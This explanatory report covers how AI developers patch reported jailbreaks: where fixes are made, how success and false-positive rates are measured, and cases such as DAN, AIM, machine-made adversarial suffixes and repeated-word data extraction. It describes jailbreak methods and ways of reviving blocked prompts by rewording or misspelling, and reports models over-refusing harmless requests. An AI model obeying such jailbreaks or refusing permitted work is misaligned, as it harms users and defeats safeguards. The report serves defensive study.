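# How developers patched reported jailbreaks of language models

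## What is a jailbreak patch, and where in the system can it be made?

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a language model that gets past the safeguards meant to make it refuse. OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers train the models behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude to refuse certain requests, such as those for working ransomware or help with a nerve agent. A model refuses these requests when they are made plainly, but may answer if the user surrounds them with the right additional text. A patch is any change the developer makes to the model, or to the system around it, to stop a jailbreak it has learned about.

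The word "patch" comes from ordinary software, where a programmer finds the faulty lines and replaces them. A language model has no such lines, and Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that software flaws are generally easier to find and fix than jailbreaks. According to Ben Hayum's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, this is because a model learns the boundary between answering and refusing from examples, and better examples sharpen that boundary but never make it exact.

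### Variants, families and breadth

Jailbreaks spread as users copy and alter them. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets, all from the year after ChatGPT's release, and found 131 clusters of related prompts. The earliest prompt in one large cluster appeared on Reddit on 8 January 2023, and a month later users were posting altered versions in other forums. A reworded or slightly altered jailbreak is a variant, and a group of jailbreaks that share one technique is a family. Families can overlap, as in one of the biggest clusters, which combined several techniques in a single long prompt.

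*Explained*, Kumari's newspaper guide for lay readers, describes the main types of jailbreak. In role-play, the user asks the model to answer as a character who is not bound by the usual rules. Other users disguise the request with coded language, odd spellings or translation. Others start with harmless questions and move in small steps towards the forbidden one.

Jailbreaks differ in breadth as well as technique. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one or a few behaviours, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of forbidden requests. Definitions differ on how wide that range must be. CNAS counts a jailbreak as universal if the same added text works across many requests, possibly in unrelated fields. Anthropic researchers Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, require only that it work consistently on most test questions in one field, such as chemical and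 biological weapons.

How a developer defines a universal jailbreak can decide whether it has one to report. Cunningham and colleagues announced that nobody had found one for their newest safeguards, because no attack drew sufficiently detailed answers to all eight test questions. But one attack succeeded on more than five of the eight, a majority, so it arguably meets their own definition. A graded scale partly avoids this problem. Anthropic has drafted one in which a technique that works on a single software vulnerability scores zero for breadth, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since proposed a rating that also grades scope, as Ferreira (2026) reported in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

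### The path of one request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for ransomware and frames the request as fiction. The developer could have stopped the message at several points in the system, and each allows a different kind of patch. Developers seldom publish how long a patch took, but what each kind requires gives a rough idea.

The **system prompt** is a set of standing instructions that the developer's software puts before the user's message. A developer can patch a jailbreak here by rewriting an instruction, for example to make clear that the rules on malware still apply to requests framed as fiction. Because the patch is only text, it can go out within hours. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) lists rapid updating as an advantage of keeping one such policy, on when the model must ask the user before a risky action, in the system message. However, the patch relies on the model obeying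 instructions, and many jailbreaks work by getting it to disregard them. The new instruction also reaches every conversation, including those of novelists who aren't seeking malware.

**Input check.** Many systems screen the prompt before the model answers, using either a blocklist (a fixed list of strings or patterns) or a safety classifier (a separate model that estimates how likely a text is to be harmful). Adding a string to a blocklist takes hours at most. Retraining a classifier takes longer because someone has to assemble examples and test the result. A blocklist entry can also block people who quote the text for an innocent reason, such as researchers studying it. Both kinds of check are limited to the information in the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who scattered fragments of a forbidden question through an innocuous document for the model to reassemble.

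**The trained model.** If the prompt gets through, the remaining defense is the model's own safety training. The developer can patch this by adding attacks of the reported kind to the training data, paired with refusals or safe answers, and training the model again. The repair takes weeks or months to reach users, in either a new snapshot (a fixed, dated version of the model) or a successor model. OpenAI's model Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credited new training techniques, but the gain came with a whole new model (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*, 2026).

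Training also has the widest side effects, because the same parameters produce all the model's other behaviour. OpenAI's biology tests suggest a tension between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. GPT-5.4 wrongly refused about 30% of the harmless requests and GPT-5.6 Sol about 1%, while the share of safe responses to the most severe requests fell from 96.1% to 94.3%. Much else changed between the two models, so the figures do not isolate a trade-off, but a developer training a model to refuse more has to track both rates.

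While the model writes, a safety classifier can score the unfinished answer every few words. Some classifiers are separate models. Others, called probes, are small detectors that use the main model's internal activations, the numbers it already computes while producing text, so they need almost no extra computation. In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built, a probe scores every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system then uses a weighted combination of both scores to decide whether to block. OpenAI's equivalent for GPT-5.6 pauses the answer while a second check runs.

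A patch here means retraining the classifier on the reported attack and similar examples, or lowering the score at which it blocks. The developer can lower that threshold by changing a setting. Retraining the classifier takes longer, but is still faster than retraining the main model. Anthropic had an improved classifier for its model Claude Fable 5 ready within 18 days of a government order in June 2026. The patched classifier also blocks more harmless requests near the forbidden topic. Because activations differ between models, a probe works with only one model, and the developer has to train another for its successor.

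In an **output check**, a classifier may read the answer alone. It can catch plain ransomware code whatever the prompt looked like, but it fails if the user has told the model to replace sensitive terms with harmless words. Cunningham and colleagues addressed this by having one classifier judge the prompt and answer together. In their tests, this halved the rate at which attackers found serious vulnerabilities but took about 50% more computation. Such a redesign takes longer than changing a threshold.

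**Later review of the account.** The developer can also review an account's past activity. The patch is then a new detection rule, followed by a warning, tighter limits or a ban. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal boundary to accounts it considers higher-risk. A detection rule can go live quickly, but it acts after the fact, so the user with the ransomware story may already have the code. OpenAI describes account-level enforcement as a coarse tool because security professionals doing legitimate work can look much like attackers. One business account may also serve thousands of people, so OpenAI lets business customers attach an identifier to each end user.

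The fast patches all change the system around the model, so an attacker who gets past a new check will find the model just as likely to answer as before. Sometimes no fast patch exists. Anthropic allows for the possibility that a jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability of the model and will take a long time to fix. In that case, a developer can still restrict who has access to the model, or withdraw it.

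### Attack success rate and false positives

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which a jailbreak gets the model to give forbidden help. The percentage means little unless the reader knows what counts as success, how the model behaves without the jailbreak and how many tries the attacker gets.

Shen and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful only if the model answered the question, rather than describing the topic in general terms. Cunningham and colleagues used an automated grader and required at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Detail matters because a jailbreak can make the model less capable. When Cunningham's group applied two attacks to a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and 32.3% under the other.

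The baseline, meaning how often the model answers the same questions without a jailbreak, matters just as much. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, answered 5.3% of questions about illegal activity when asked directly, 51.7% on average with a jailbreak, and all of them with the most effective one. For political lobbying, which OpenAI's rules also forbade, the model answered 96.7% of direct questions and a smaller share with a jailbreak, so a high success rate in that category would not be evidence that a jailbreak works.

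Attackers can also keep trying after a failed attempt. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives misuse rates as the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and lists 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon on chemical weapons. If attempts were independent, at least one of twenty would succeed about 69% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer may ban the account before the twentieth, but a low single-attempt rate is still less reassuring than it looks. The research organisation FAR.AI instead reports how much a break costs. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did not break.

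A false positive is a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. Any developer can bring the attack success rate to zero by refusing everything, so a success rate is incomplete without a false-positive rate. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set most of the classifiers they compared to refuse 0.1% of conversations in a public collection of chats, then counted the attacks that got through. On real traffic, their final system flagged 0.05% of requests, while an early version had refused 0.38%. Both figures include correct blocks, so they are upper limits on the false positives. Developers sometimes choose to accept more false positives, as Anthropic did when it set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless.

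### How far a patch reaches

A developer who reports that it has fixed a jailbreak may mean very different things. There are three levels to tell apart:

- The patch stops the exact prompt that someone reported.
- It stops variants in the same family, including ones the developer has not seen.
- It stops jailbreaks from other families.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the difference. A role-play jailbreak succeeds in 80% of attempts before the patch. A tester also tries new paraphrases of it and an unrelated jailbreak that hides the request in a code. Columns A, B and C show three possible outcomes after the patch.

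| Attack success rate (invented) | Before | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reported prompt | 80% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Fresh paraphrases | 75% | 72% | 6% | 5% |
| Unrelated family | 60% | 61% | 58% | 14% |

The top row is the same in all three outcomes, so if a developer publishes only the drop from 80% to 1%, outsiders can't tell which outcome it achieved.

In A, the patch recognises little beyond the text of the prompt, as one would expect from a blocklist entry, and an attacker can get around it with a few minutes of rewording. In B, the patch covers the role-play technique, so attackers have to use another, but the encoded request still works about as often as before. With 100 attempts per cell, chance alone moves a rate near 60% by about five points, so neither 61% nor 58% indicates a change. In C, the patch seems to carry over to other families, but the tester should also run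 a set of harmless requests before concluding that it does. If refusals of those have risen from 1% to 20%, the system has mostly become more reluctant to answer anything.

The paraphrases also have to be ones the developer did not train on, or the middle row only repeats the top one. To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with other classifiers on attacks from people whose attempts had never gone into the training data. OpenAI reported that further mitigations cut the success rate of its best automatically discovered jailbreak from 10.0% to 0%, but it gave the result for that attack only. This is good evidence at the first level but provides none at the other two.

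Real results rarely fit the columns neatly. Shen and colleagues ran the same public jailbreaks against successive snapshots of GPT-3.5. Between June and November 2023, the average success rate for the major jailbreak clusters fell from 67.1% to 10.3%. The rate for direct questions stayed at about 41%, so the model had not become stricter overall. It also refused to add one and one when the request was placed inside one of the blocked prompts. Shen and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak prompts.

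Paraphrasing then raised the average back to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, though a typical prompt needed seven to ten rewordings before it beat its old rate. Misspelling one word in ten raised the highest success rate of any prompt from 47.7% to 85.7%. This result lies somewhere between A and B, because the safeguard stopped most exact prompts and made working variants take longer to find. The success rate of prompts from smaller clusters had also dropped, from 61.4% to 16.2%, which might suggest that the safeguard had some effect on other families. But those prompts were also public, so OpenAI could have collected them just as the researchers did.

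## How can outsiders tell what was patched?

Outsiders often have to infer from a prompt's failure whether developers patched anything, because they can't see the training data, the classifiers or (usually) the system prompt. Shen and colleagues, for example, had to infer OpenAI's safeguard in GPT-3.5 from its effects.

It helps to sort the evidence for a patch into three grades:

- Disclosed with data: the developer says at least roughly what it changed and publishes a measurement from before and after. OpenAI's before-and-after result for its best automatically discovered jailbreak belongs here.
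- Announced without detail: the developer, or a body that has dealt with it, states that the jailbreak is fixed, but does not explain how or how well.
- Inferred: the developer has confirmed nothing, and users or researchers have noticed that a prompt no longer works.

The grades rank patches by what outsiders know about them, not by how well they work. An unannounced patch may work better than one with published figures, and outsiders usually can't repeat the tests behind those figures.

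Press reports tend not to distinguish strong evidence of a patch from weak evidence. The trade publication SecurityWeek described a researcher's trick of hiding requests in encoded text and emojis, then tried the prompts and concluded that OpenAI had patched the flaw because it could not reproduce the result. Its later article, *ChatGPT, DeepSeek Vulnerable to AI Jailbreaks*, described two older role-play jailbreaks as patched in ChatGPT without giving any evidence a reader could check. Both claims may still be true.

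### The DAN prompts

The best-known early jailbreak is DAN, short for "do anything now". The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT’s evil twin, DAN* (2023) traces it to a 22-year-old student, named only as Walker, who posted the prompt on Reddit in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. The prompt was an instruction to play a character who did not have to follow OpenAI's rules. In that role, ChatGPT gave opinions on Hitler and blamed the CIA for President Kennedy's death.

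Within days, some users found that the prompt had stopped working. ChatGPT now refused certain questions even in character, including some about covid-19, and reminding it to stay in the role did not help. Walker and others suspected that OpenAI was closing the loopholes he had found. They changed the wording until it worked again and posted the results as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. Later they noticed that simply asking ChatGPT to pretend was no longer enough, so DAN 5.0 added a points game and a threat to the character's existence. This version worked and went viral in February 2023.

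Users had good reason to suspect that OpenAI was patching DAN. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had told The Washington Post in December that the company was updating ChatGPT's model every week, so it could have responded to a Reddit post within days. But weekly updates could also have changed ChatGPT's behaviour for unrelated reasons. OpenAI declined to comment, so the early DAN patches remain an inference. Small changes of wording revived the prompt, which suggests that any patch was narrow, but nobody measured how often each version worked before and after it supposedly failed.

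People who wrote jailbreaks evidently believed that publicity led to patches. Shen and colleagues found Discord users who asked others to keep prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. One cluster of prompts that started on Discord took 109 days to reach prompt-sharing websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Prompts also grew longer over 2023, with peaks in June, September and November, when OpenAI released new versions of ChatGPT with stronger security features. The extra length may not have helped, since length correlated only weakly with success across the prompts that the researchers tested (0.156), and that correlation could easily be chance.

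### Testing old prompts on new versions

Shen and colleagues also recorded how long prompts stayed in circulation. They found posts from the basic DAN family over 276 days, from January to October 2023, though the family had circulated somewhat longer because Walker posted his original the previous December. The larger clusters lasted 208 days on average, and the small ones lasted 42. Shen and colleagues suggest that continued patching may have ended the spread of the DAN family in October. However, these figures are based on posts, and people can keep sharing a prompt that has stopped working or lose interest in one that still works.

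"Do Anything Now" ran a controlled test of whether jailbreak prompts worked. It combined five prompts from each of the 11 largest clusters with 390 questions in 13 forbidden categories, and asked every combination five times, which made 107,250 samples. The paper ran this test on six models, but compared successive versions only for GPT-3.5. It tested a single snapshot of GPT-4, so its results can't show how OpenAI patched that model over time.

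The average jailbreak success rate on GPT-3.5 barely changed between the March and June 2023 snapshots, going from 68.5% to 67.1%. OpenAI was therefore not steadily closing public jailbreaks in this model that spring, at least in the version programmers could use. The sharp drop came with the November snapshot, on which 39 of the 55 prompts fell below a 10% success rate. Three prompts from smaller clusters, two from Discord and one from a website, still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

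An independent study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a range of tasks. Its jailbreak test used one prompt, AIM, the most popular on a large public jailbreak site. AIM tells a story in which the model plays an amoral chatbot. The researchers wrote 100 questions that the models were not supposed to answer, asked each one with and without AIM, and labelled the responses by hand.

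| Share of questions answered directly | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked plainly | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, with AIM | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, asked plainly | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, with AIM | 100% | 96% |

The jailbreak worked about as well on GPT-3.5 in June as in March, which agrees with the larger study. On GPT-4, its success rate fell by more than half, and Chen and colleagues concluded that the update gave the model a stronger defense. But GPT-4 still answered nearly one question in three directly, and Shen and colleagues were still finding posts from what appears to be the AIM family in December 2023.

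### What else can make a jailbreak fail

A drop like GPT-4's looks like a patch, but several other changes could produce it.

One possible explanation for a drop in a jailbreak's success rate is that the developer made the model stricter about everything. When asked sensitive questions without a jailbreak, GPT-4's June version answered about three quarters fewer than before (5%, down from 21%), while its answers under AIM fell by 60%. Chen and colleagues also found that its response rate on ordinary opinion-poll questions dropped from 97.6% to 22.1%. A general change of policy could therefore account for the whole improvement, and the figures give no particular reason to think that OpenAI had worked on AIM. The November result for GPT-3.5 is much better evidence of a targeted repair, because the jailbreaks' success rate fell sharply while answers to plain questions held steady.

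General retraining can also accidentally stop a jailbreak from working. GPT-4 followed some instructions less reliably in June than in March. When Chen and colleagues told it to avoid apologies and phrases like "as an AI model", it complied on 74% of sensitive questions in March and 19% in June. AIM depends on the model following instructions about a character, so a model that has become worse at following instructions may also be harder to jailbreak this way. The researchers suspected that worse instruction-following lay behind several of the changes they saw, though they did not test this for AIM. If it did weaken AIM, some of the apparent repair was a side effect, and OpenAI could have undone it by making the model better at following instructions.

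A jailbreak can also fail by chance, because the software picks each next word partly at random and a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a jailbreak works in 60% of attempts and the developer changes nothing. A user who tries it three times has about a 6% chance of seeing three failures. If a thousand people on a forum do this, about 64 of them will see only failures and could report in good faith, but wrongly, that the developer has patched it.

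Random variation between runs is also a problem for researchers, though a milder one. Chen and colleagues lowered the randomness setting, but two runs of GPT-3.5 still disagreed on 2.8% of opinion questions with the March version and 7.0% with the June version. The fall from 100% to 96% under the AIM jailbreak is four questions in a hundred, too few to count as evidence of a patch.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) proposes a method borrowed from laboratory measurement. Before comparing two versions of a model, the tester compares two separate samples from the same version. Any difference between those samples is noise, and only a larger difference between versions counts as a change. If the tester finds no change, the report should state how large a change the test could have missed. Few press or forum reports of a patched jailbreak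 give either the noise level or the size of change that could have been missed.

The tester also has to use the same settings for both versions. Kaplan trained an open model on harmful medical advice and found that its answers looked almost normal when it reasoned step by step before replying, but the damage appeared when he turned the reasoning off. The model was small and the experiment involved no patches, but it suggests that an outsider who tests an old version with one reasoning setting and a new version with another could easily mistake the effect of the setting for a patch.

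#### The chat product and the API

The people who used DAN typed it into ChatGPT, but both research teams sent their prompts through OpenAI's API, which lets programmers use a model in their own software. The same model can give different results through the two routes because the developer can add a separate system prompt, filters and account limits to the chat product.

Shen and colleagues ran jailbroken answers from the March version of GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a safety classifier. Filtering the answers this way cut the success rate of the most effective prompt by 43 percentage points, from 99.4% to about 56%, but the average cut across all prompts was only 9 points. If a company added this filter to its chat product, users of that prompt might think the model had been repaired, while someone who tested the same model through the API would see no difference.

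API testers also can't always tell from a model's name which version they are testing. OpenAI offers some models as dated snapshots, which made the 2023 comparisons possible, but developers can move other names from one version to the next. Kaplan cites a 2026 test in which Kirgis and colleagues ran ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed by the second run. A tester who finds such a change can't say when it happened, or whether it arrived in one update or several.

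Without snapshots, researchers have to infer when a model was updated from changes in its behavior. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT's answers month by month and recorded sudden shifts between March and April and between June and July. On one reading-comprehension test, the score dropped from 58% to 48% in the spring. The researchers guessed, sensibly, that OpenAI had released new versions at those points. But a tester who saw a jailbreak fail in April would have known only that something about ChatGPT had probably changed.

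#### How much a careful test can establish

An outsider with enough controls can rule out most of these explanations. Shen and colleagues used plain questions, repeated samples and fixed model snapshots. GPT-3.5 refused a harmless sum when it was attached to the jailbreak, which showed that the jailbreak's text triggered the block.

That doesn't show where OpenAI made the repair. A filter in front of the model would block the sum, but a model that OpenAI had trained on the same public prompts might also refuse it. The difference matters for predicting how long the repair will last and whether it will carry over to the next model, but only OpenAI could have confirmed which method it used.

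### Two jailbreaks with public notices

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software can often report it to a neutral coordinator, who contacts the maker and later publishes a notice. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this since 1988, and in January 2025 it handled a jailbreak the same way.

Dave Kuszmar discovered in November 2024 that he could confuse ChatGPT about what year it was. If he set a conversation in a past century and moved gradually towards a forbidden subject, the model would give help it normally refused. According to SC Media, he went to CERT/CC after failing to reach OpenAI directly. The German technology site heise online reported that OpenAI had referred him to Bugcrowd, a platform for reporting software flaws.

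CERT/CC notified OpenAI of the jailbreak on 16 December 2024 and published its notice, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions*, 45 days later, on 30 January 2025. When CERT/CC staff reproduced the jailbreak, ChatGPT removed the prompt from the conversation, with a message that it broke the rules, and then answered it anyway, so some filter had recognised the attack without stopping the reply.

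The notice is much less informative about the repair. CERT/CC wrote that OpenAI had "mitigated" the vulnerability and quoted a spokesperson's general statement about making models safer, but gave no date for the change, no mechanism and no success rate. BleepingComputer, a security news site, received the same statement from OpenAI, but in its own tests the jailbreak still worked, with only some mitigations in place, such as the deletion of prompts (Digitpatrox republished the report). The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a developer can describe a partial repair as mitigation. An outsider can't tell from the notice whether OpenAI had blocked Kuszmar's exact prompts, the whole trick with dates, or only some of the attempts.

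A second notice, three months later, is even harder to interpret. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) describes two techniques that worked with almost identical wording on most of the big chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The first placed one fictional scenario inside another, and the second asked the model how it should not reply. CERT/CC wrote that various vendors had provided statements and altered their services, but its table of seven vendors includes a statement only from DeepSeek and lists none received from the other six. DeepSeek classed the report as a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections, but did not announce a specific fix.

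Those companies may have replied by some other route. But the notice doesn't identify which services changed, so nobody can use it to confirm that any particular chatbot was fixed. Although the procedure worked well for getting a report to several companies at once, CERT/CC could publish only what the companies chose to tell it about the repairs.

### Why developers disclose so little

In August 2024, no technology company yet had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic was starting to test one for universal jailbreaks. Such bounty programmes have since become the main official route for reporting the most dangerous jailbreaks, and they have secrecy terms.

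Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, participants may reveal that the programme exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's consent to disclose any jailbreak, "even resolved ones". OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer ten questions on biological and chemical risks. Its non-disclosure agreement covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. OpenAI (2026) turned a successor to this bounty into an ongoing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000, but participants must still sign a non-disclosure agreement.

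These terms affect what the public learns about patches as well as attacks. The person who found a jailbreak is well placed to check whether the patch works and whether a slightly changed version of the jailbreak gets around it, but if they signed the agreement, they may be unable to publish what they find.

Developers have a serious reason for secrecy, since a working jailbreak for weapons questions could help somebody do great harm if it became public before the fix was ready. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, accept this, although they are among the harshest critics of the present system. Both have reported jailbreaks to developers, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers before release. They object that the secrecy has no end date. In ordinary software security, the finder of a flaw traditionally keeps quiet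 for a few months while the maker prepares a fix, and then publishes. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let jailbreak researchers describe their work in general terms after a repair or a fixed waiting period, while the full prompts and harmful answers stay secret.

Secrecy has some value even after a repair. Rewording revived a blocked prompt on GPT-3.5, so a description of a "resolved" jailbreak may help attackers find a version that still works. The same technique may also work on another company's model. But that risk is also an argument against the current agreements, which, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, do not clearly allow a researcher to warn the other company. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged for its member companies to share information about jailbreaks, but how much they share is not public. Publishing a general description after a waiting period seems to address most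 of the safety concern, and would at least let outsiders learn that the developer had made a repair.

Developers may also have less respectable motives. They grade the severity of reports themselves, often by criteria they don't publish, and a company that advertises its model's resistance to attack has little incentive to announce a successful attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite the worry that someone suing a company could use its record of known dangers to prove negligence. They show that this incentive exists, but not that any company ignored a report because of it.

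Researchers who don't take part in bounty programmes have few ways to report jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says a disclosure programme is the wrong tool because such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. Critics reply that some defenses can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Google directs people to the feedback buttons in its products, where they can mark an answer as unsafe but have nowhere to explain the method that produced it.

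In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the email address SpaceXAI provides, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. If the jailbreak later stopped working, he could not have known whether his report was the reason.

Shen and colleagues had a similar experience with their much larger collection. They sent their findings to OpenAI and four other organisations, but only LMSYS, the group behind the open model Vicuna, had acknowledged them by the time they submitted their paper.

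Some newer reporting routes are more open. Anthropic's HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 requires no NDA and lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws directly into CERT/CC's process. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to create an independent clearinghouse that would publish, for each model, how many jailbreaks people had reported, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them. The public has no such record, and both the clearinghouse and FLARE-AI would depend on developers agreeing to take part.

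## What can be fixed without retraining anything?

A developer can deploy a fix for a reported jailbreak the same day if it doesn't require changing the model. The developer can block a piece of text, withdraw a feature that the jailbreak needs, or add a line to the system prompt. How useful the fix is depends on how easily an attacker can get around it, since the model itself is unchanged.

### Blocking strings and patterns

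A blocklist entry can be an exact attack string or a more general pattern, such as one word repeated hundreds of times. A pattern also catches messages that nobody has sent before. Both kinds of entry take little compute to check, and a programmer can read the rule to see what it will block.

#### Machine-made suffixes

In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gave developers some obvious strings to block. It describes a program that writes jailbreaks automatically. The program produces a suffix, a short run of apparent nonsense that a user pastes after a request the model would normally refuse. It starts from placeholder characters and swaps them one at a time, keeping the swaps that make the model more likely to open its answer by agreeing to help. The program needs a model's parameters to choose good swaps,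 so the researchers ran it on small open models and then tried the suffixes on commercial ones.

| Share of 388 harmful requests answered | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Request, asking the model to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Best single short suffix | 47.4% | 34.5% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
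| At least one of four suffixes works | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The fourth suffix was the three short ones joined together. PaLM 2, Google's model at the time, also got eight tries at each request, so its figures are not quite comparable with the others.

The researchers told Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about the attack only a few days before publication, Metz (2023) reported in The New York Times. On the day the news came out, the programmer Simon Willison tried one of the published strings on ChatGPT, and it still worked (Willison (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*). Zou and colleagues predicted on their website that some of the exact strings would stop working after a while. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #17* later reported that the companies had taken "preliminary measures". Two of the researchers worked at the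 center, so it was well placed to know, but it gave no details. The companies' own statements were general. Google, for instance, mentioned continued tuning of a safety classifier for its chatbot Bard, according to SC Media's *Researchers find universal jailbreak prompts for multiple AI chat models*. This repair therefore belongs in the "announced without detail" grade, and nobody outside the companies can say whether it was a blocklist.

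If the fix only blocked the published suffixes, it can't have stopped many attacks. The search program makes some of its choices at random, so running it again produces a different suffix, and the researchers found two of theirs this way. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, told Metz that anybody could make as many as they wanted in a short time. The researchers had also left some suffixes unpublished.

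A developer who blocked the most successful suffix would still have faced the others. In the PaLM 2 column, the best short suffix worked on 36.1% of requests, but at least one of the four worked on 66%, so the suffixes must have succeeded on partly different requests.

A broader filter that rejects anything resembling gibberish could also block the error logs, computer code and badly scanned documents that users paste in, and an attacker could search for suffixes that read like ordinary text. Filtering harmful requests by their wording doesn't look much better. When the suffixes failed on GPT-3.5, one of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request, and nearly all of them then went through.

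Some chatbots also seem to have checked their answers for forbidden words. *MasterKey* (2023) timed the replies of services including Bard and Bing Chat and inferred that a keyword filter was screening the text as the model produced it.

#### The endlessly repeated word

The attack in the second episode of 2023 was much easier to describe in a rule. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while the model stopped repeating the word and printed unrelated text, some of it copied exactly from its training data. One answer contained a real email address and phone number. The team spent about $200 to recover more than ten thousand memorized passages.

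This jailbreak is unusual because the user never asks for anything that sounds forbidden. It still counts as one because it bypassed training that had made the model appear to have memorized almost nothing. Under the attack, ChatGPT emitted training data about 150 times as often as normal.

OpenAI had far more time to respond than the companies had with the suffixes. Milad Nasr noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July, and on 31 July the team realised that the text came from training data. They sent OpenAI a draft of the paper on 30 August and published it on 28 November, after the customary 90 days.

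By the time of publication, the request to repeat the word no longer worked in ChatGPT. Reporters at 404 Media tried it and got a notice that it had been "denied", and they wrote that OpenAI had patched the flaw (404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*). However, The Decoder's *Research team exploits ChatGPT vulnerability to extract training data* reported that the request still produced a result from a GPT-3.5 model that Microsoft sold through its Azure cloud service. Both tests were informal, but together they are consistent with OpenAI having put a filter in front of its own product that did not protect copies of the model running elsewhere.

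*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a companion post, describes two possible repairs that the researchers considered fairly simple. A developer could have trained the model to refuse to repeat a word forever, or filtered out prompts and answers in which a word recurs many times. Few people have a legitimate need for endless repetition, so false positives would do little harm.

They also argued, using a distinction from computer security, that neither repair would solve the problem. A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that somebody could attack, and an exploit is a particular attack that uses it. Their example is a website that pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, so a visitor can type a command that deletes a table of records. A filter that rejects any message containing "drop table" would stop that exploit, but the site would still paste visitors' other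 commands into its database. The proper fix is to rewrite the site so that the database never treats a visitor's text as a command.

A filter for repetition could block the repeated-word exploit against ChatGPT, but it would not fix the underlying vulnerability. According to the researchers, the model had memorized part of its training data, and a user could push it out of its usual chatbot behaviour. Another exploit of the same vulnerability might not involve a repeated word, and the filter would let it through.

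The distinction between a vulnerability and an exploit also applies to jailbreaks generally. Safety training makes a model unlikely to write ransomware, but the model can still do it, and each jailbreak is one way of drawing out that ability. Unlike the website's owner in the database comparison, though, developers of language models have no known and complete fix. Zou and colleagues pointed out that a similar problem in image recognition remained unsolved after a decade of work. Telling a developer to fix the vulnerability instead of the exploit is therefore not much help, at least in the short run.

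An exploit patch is therefore more useful when the next exploit is harder to find. The repeated-word exploit seems to have been a rare find. Nasr and colleagues could not make it work on any other commercial model they tested, and they estimated that people had spent over a billion hours with ChatGPT before anyone understood what the exploit could do. A few other people noticed the strange output that August but did not recognise it as training data. Blocking the exploit may well have given OpenAI some time. Blocking a suffix is less useful because the attacker already has a program that makes more of them.

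### Withdrawing a feature

Filters have to recognise an attack, and attackers can always change how it looks. If the attack relies on a product feature, the developer can avoid this problem by removing the feature.

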